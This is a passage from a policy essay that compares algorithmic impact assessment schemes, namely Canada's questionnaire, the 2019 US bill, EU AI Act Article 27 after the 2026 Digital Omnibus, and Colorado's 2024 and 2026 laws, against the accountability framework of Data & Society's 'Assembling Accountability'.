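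Plaintiffs also need information that only the developer has. Developers have a reason not to collect it, since they can be liable for failing to act on a danger they know about. A duty to assess would make it harder for them to stay ignorant. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators accused YouTube of restricting their work because of their race. They pointed out that Google had dismissed the researcher Timnit Gebru, who they said had complained about the company's biased filtering tools. The court rejected this evidence because it could not tell whether YouTube used the same tools.

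Better documentation might have helped the creators' discrimination claim, which failed for lack of evidence that YouTube had discriminated intentionally. But their free-speech claim would still have failed, because they could not show that YouTube, a private company, was acting as part of the state. The law itself therefore creates some of the obstacles in cases like this, which Metcalf and colleagues treat as problems of standing and missing information.

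Expert evidence is a third obstacle. Metcalf and colleagues explain that judges decide whether to admit it partly by asking whether other specialists have reviewed and generally accept the expert's method, and specialists still disagree about how to study algorithms. A related 2023 paper, *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, names the same three obstacles. Both papers propose that AIA laws give people procedural rights, such as the right to see and contest an assessment. Someone who could not prove that the algorithm injured them might then be able to sue over a bad assessment.

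This may work less well than the authors hope. By their own account, the Supreme Court's decisions in *Clapper* (2013) and *Spokeo* (2016) established that fear of harm and "bare procedural violations" are not enough for standing. A flawed AIA alone would therefore not give a plaintiff standing in federal court. A rejected job applicant could probably also point to a real injury, but an advocacy group with no rejected members might not be able to.

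Rights to information can help even without an AIA. Drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola used European data protection law to demand data about their pay, work assignments and suspensions. According to the 2022 paper, the drivers won, and the companies had to disclose the data and explain how they used it.

### Is the framework too open to enforce?

The ten components give a regulator good questions to ask but no required answers. Data & Society recommends no particular arrangement and offers no test of when an assessment is complete. A company could fill in every row of the table badly, and an inspector would have little basis for rejecting the result. Data & Society itself lists vague law as a failure mode.

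Moss, Singh and colleagues left these matters open on purpose. In *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (2021), a blog post that accompanied the report, they argue that no legislature could define the right measurements in advance for every case, because it would need too many kinds of expertise. When Congress passed NEPA, it created a duty to assess without having to understand every pollutant, and scientists, campaigners and judges worked out the details over decades. Moss and colleagues accept that companies will do some of the measuring themselves, but they think the worst outcome is that companies "get to choose the metrics".

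They are right that no list of harms can be shown to be complete. But their own account of legal endogeneity suggests that companies will choose the metrics if the law does not set them. Companies have the staff, the data and a product to sell, while the people affected may not know that a system exists. Settling on a measure through decades of litigation is also slow when the product may change every few months.

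A law can leave the list of harms open and still require a few minimum measures, name the body that may reject an assessment, and specify what new evidence would reopen one. Metcalf and colleagues move in this direction in their 2022 paper. They recommend that the public have access at least to a system's purpose and limits, the features it was trained on, its fairness criteria, and enough information to compare the developer's claims with its real performance. An inspector could check whether a company had published this information. Metcalf and colleagues also want researchers to have access to assessments, and regulators to work with the bodies that set technical standards.

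Moss and colleagues' reliance on consensus is harder to defend. If everyone has to agree before a harm counts as an impact, a company can block the process by refusing to agree. Under NEPA, developers have no such veto, because the agency decides and its opponents can sue. Moss and colleagues allow for "dissensus" among the experts but do not specify who would decide when it persists.

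## What has the argument changed in AI governance, and do current rules meet its test?

Laws on AI can resemble the advice in *Assembling Accountability* without having been influenced by it. The evidence of influence is stronger when a rule's drafters cite the 2021 works, and stronger still when one of the five authors helped write the rule. For the schemes compared below, there is at most a resemblance. Canada introduced its questionnaire in 2019, and American legislators proposed the Algorithmic Accountability Act that year, so both predate the works. The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, only weeks after the FAccT conference. Colorado passed its AI law in 2024, and *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024) traces the law's framework to a Connecticut bill. Connecticut's drafters may have read the works, but any influence on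 Colorado's law would then be indirect.

Britain's Institute for the Future of Work recommends Data & Society's report in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment for the Public Interest*, a page in its online library, and the Digital Government Hub lists the report as a resource. People could therefore find it, but these listings don't show whether anyone used it. The authors also kept working on the problem. In March 2022 Metcalf called for new ways of assessing algorithms in the public interest, in a post that GCDI, a digital research group at the City University of New York, summarised.

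Watkins and colleagues mention human rights assessments that Facebook and Google had commissioned by 2019, before either work appeared. Elish listed Google as an affiliation on the paper by Metcalf and colleagues and could have brought its ideas to the company, but this does not show that Google acted on them.

The authors' framework suggests four questions to ask of each scheme, whatever its origins. In 2021 they judged the Canadian and American schemes and the first draft of the European one.

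| Scheme | What counts as an impact? | Who is the forum? | Who can read the result? | Is there a duty to consult affected people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire, as of 2021 | A risk score based on the agency's answers | Voters and courts, indirectly | The public | The agency answers for itself |
| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2019 bill | Effects in regulated fields such as lending, especially discrimination | A federal regulator | The company decides | No |
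| EU AI Act, Article 27, as amended in 2026 | Specific risks of harm to the groups a system is likely to affect | A national market surveillance authority | That authority | No |
| Colorado's 2024 law, now repealed | Risks of unlawful discrimination | The attorney general | The attorney general, on request | No |
| Colorado's 2026 law | It requires no assessment | The attorney general | People receive notices about their own cases | Only when the attorney general writes rules |

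### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, told agencies that use automated decision systems to complete an electronic survey. Software turns the answers into a risk score. Data & Society quotes some of the questions, which vary in how directly they concern harm. One is whether the effects of a decision are reversible, which matters greatly to the person affected. Another is whether the project attracts extensive public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which is mainly a risk to the agency. If a "yes" raises the score, as one would expect, a system will be rated less risky when it has escaped public attention.

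Critics of the survey objected that yes-or-no answers do not show how officials reached them or what they took "impact" to mean. Data & Society agreed that the score might help an agency choose between vendors, but concluded that the process could not serve as a forum. Its analysis softens this verdict slightly by treating elections, public comments and lawsuits as the forum for schemes of this kind, and by noting that the public can read the documents. However, few voters will choose a government based on one agency's software.

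The defence department exposed a different weakness when it exempted a hiring tool meant to increase diversity because the tool did not make the final decision. Canada's privacy commissioner said the department had skirted federal rules, according to a *Globe and Mail* report that Data & Society cites. The department's reasoning would exempt many systems, including Allegheny County's screening tool. A human made the final decision there, but the county used the tool specifically for its recommendations.

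Colorado's new law closes this gap better. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software if its output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. A tool that drew up a shortlist for human managers would almost certainly qualify.

### The American bill of 2019

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would have applied to private companies above a certain size that used data from regulated fields such as lending, housing and medicine. They would have had to assess each new system before selling or using it, as well as systems already in use. But each company would have decided whether to publish the results.

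For this reason, Data & Society thought the bill "would lack teeth". It argued that nobody could examine or judge an assessment without a forum, which is a little confusing because Data & Society also identifies a federal regulator as the bill's forum. The objection makes more sense if it is about secrecy. If only the regulator reads an assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator read it carefully or whether the company chose a convenient measure.

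Parties to a lawsuit could have obtained the documents, which would have helped someone who already had a case but done little for a rejected borrower who did not know an algorithm was involved. The bill lapsed without becoming law. When Data & Society published its report in 2021, the press expected the bill's sponsors to try again.

### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

Data & Society thought the European Commission's draft had more in common with industrial safety rules than with impact assessment. Developers would document their systems, and a certifying organisation would check riskier products against the standards. The draft gave the public few chances to take part, dispute a system's purpose or obtain redress. It also divided oversight among the regulators of finance, medicine and other sectors, which would scatter the expertise needed to audit algorithms. Data & Society still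 called the draft a significant step forward, because a company that must explain its design decisions has a reason to make them more carefully.

The Act now also contains something much closer to an AIA. Article 27, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies to the "deployer", the organisation that uses a system. Public bodies and private providers of public services have to assess most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III before they first use them. So do lenders that score people's credit and insurers that price life and health cover. The assessment has to describe:

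- how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

This order is good by the authors' own standard, because the deployer has to think about people and harms before choosing any measure. For instance, a city that uses software to allocate social housing would have to consider which applicants it might wrongly turn away, rather than simply report the software's average accuracy.

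However, unlike environmental law, Article 27 does not require a comparison between the system and an alternative, such as the caseworkers it replaces. The Act classes hiring software as high-risk, but Article 27 does not require a private company that screens applicants with it to assess how it affects their rights, unless the company provides a public service.

The deployer must send its results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but need not wait for its approval. This gives the assessment an outside forum, which Canada's questionnaire lacked. Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish the assessment or speak to the tenants, patients or borrowers concerned. The public can learn about the assessment only through another provision or if the deployer chooses to disclose it.

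The deployer also decides whether anything has changed enough to need an update. In similar cases it may reuse an old assessment, or one by the system's supplier. A supplier can test its product thoroughly and still know little about the town where a council will use it.

The EU's AI Office has to produce a template questionnaire. In Johnson and Heidari's experiment, students began to worry about stereotyping or children when their form raised the subject. Officials who complete the European template may respond in the same way. If they do, the Office's choice of questions will determine much of what counts as an impact.

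### The Digital Omnibus

European legislators amended the Act in July 2026, before deployers had to carry out any of these assessments. In the recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they explained that technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. The duties for Annex III systems, including Article 27, will now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. AI that falls under the Act because it is part of a regulated product has until August 2, 2028, but Article 27 does not cover such products.

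Delaying rules because standards are late fits Data & Society's comparison with industrial safety rules, since manufacturers need standards to know whether a product complies. However, a public body could ask its tenants how a housing system might hurt them without waiting for a standard.

*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other campaign groups that opposed the amendments, points out that the delay may also let systems already on the market by December 2027 avoid the full duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Suppliers therefore have a reason to launch early. Older systems used by public authorities will have to comply, but not until August 2, 2030.

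The amendments also changed how the rights assessment relates to the data protection assessment that many deployers already have to complete. Before the Omnibus, the rights assessment had to "complement" the data protection assessment where they overlapped, according to the earlier text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. Now a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment. EDRi welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment, which it says industry had pressed legislators to remove or replace, but fears that some deployers will cite their data protection paperwork and do no further assessment.

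The two assessments often look for different things. Data & Society describes a data protection assessment of Germany's Covid app that listed hackers, businesses and intelligence agencies as possible attackers. It defined the harms as damage to things like confidentiality and data minimisation. Someone who lost a week's wages after a false warning from such an app would have suffered a different kind of harm, even if nobody had stolen any data. EDRi adds that automation can affect people's rights without using personal data.

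The new wording gives deployers less freedom than EDRi's worst case suggests. Deployers may rely on the data protection assessment only where it already meets one of Article 27's requirements, so a deployer that never considered discrimination would still be breaking the law. But the market surveillance authority would have to notice the gap. EDRi also objects that equality bodies and other defenders of fundamental rights will have to rely more on these authorities for access to documents, which makes it harder for those bodies and defenders to find such gaps themselves.

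### Colorado drops its assessment

Colorado nearly became the first American state with a broad AI law in force. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, despite concerns about its effect on innovation. Legislators later moved its start from February to June 30, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 25B-004*, 2025). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The repeal followed complaints from industry and the federal government (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI was still pending in May and could delay the new law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

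The 2024 law would have required organisations to assess any AI system that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Some small organisations were exempt. The rest would have had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a major change, a stricter timetable than Europe's. They would have analysed the risk of unlawful discrimination, described what they had done to reduce it, and listed the metrics they used to evaluate the system. The analysis would not have covered harms other than discrimination against protected groups.

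The attorney general could have demanded to see an assessment, but journalists could not have obtained it from the state, because the law exempted it from public records requests. The public would have had only a general statement on the organisation's website. An organisation that complied with the law would also have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted this presumption, but an assessment that used a poor measure might still have helped to protect the company that wrote it. This could plausibly have led to the legal endogeneity that the authors feared, but the law was repealed before anyone could see whether it would.

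*Senate Bill 26-189* drops the earlier law's assessment but keeps a version of its individual rights. An organisation must tell people that it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, correct factual errors in the data, and ask for a human to reconsider the case "to the extent commercially reasonable".

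Take the hiring software that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified women and 10% of qualified men. Under the new law, a rejected woman would learn that software had influenced the decision, and she could correct her record if it left out a qualification. She would not learn that the software wrongly rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men. That discrimination is visible only across many cases, but she receives information only about her own, and nobody has to measure the difference.

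She could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. The new law divides the fault between the developer and the employer, and voids contract clauses that would shift one party's liability to the other. Knowing which product the employer used would also fill a gap in the evidence that weakened the creators' case in *Newman v. Google*. But she couldn't sue under the new law itself. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem.

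### The case for self-assessment

Of the schemes in the table, only Canada's has so far required anyone to complete an assessment. The American bill lapsed, Colorado repealed its requirement before it took effect, and the European requirement is a year away. Europe and Colorado therefore have no compulsory assessments to compare with what later happened to people. The dispute over whether organisations should assess themselves has to rest largely on argument, and the case for self-assessment is stronger than the authors sometimes allow.

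Assessment costs money, including public money. In a fiscal note, the Colorado General Assembly (2024) expected state agencies to spend more on documentation, testing and appeals under the original law. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the law's replacement to criticism that its duties would stifle innovation. An annual assessment would burden a small company with one product and no lawyers more than a large one.

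Regulators may also lack the staff to serve as an effective external forum. To carry out its new law, Colorado gave its Department of Law $46,190 for 2026–27, assuming the work would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee, or about 830 hours a year. If that person had to review impact assessments and spent one day on each, about 100 files would fill the year, with no time left to investigate any of them.

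The organisation that built or bought a system knows it best and can choose a measure that suits the system. Rice and colleagues note that critics of New York City's Local Law 144, which sets fixed measures for auditing hiring tools, said it imposed undeveloped standards or inappropriate metrics. Colorado's 2024 law avoided this by letting each organisation decide how to test for bias, but civil society groups objected that this gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

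Data & Society objects that companies have strong financial reasons to keep accountability internal, where outsiders cannot question the choice of measure. For example, a hiring vendor could truthfully report a disparity of zero without disclosing how many qualified people its software had rejected.

Cost and limited staff are good reasons to assess fewer systems or to require less information about each. They are weaker reasons to keep assessments secret. Publishing a finished assessment costs very little, and it lets journalists, rivals and campaigners do some of the checking that a regulator cannot afford, as critics of Germany's Covid app did.

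Trade secrets justify only some secrecy. A company may have good reason to hide its source code or the exact weight it gives to each factor, but a competitor would probably gain much less from the error rates for different groups or a list of the people the company consulted. Colorado's new law allows organisations to withhold trade secrets from the people they turn down, but requires them to tell those people that they have done so. A similar rule for published assessments would at least let readers know where to ask questions.
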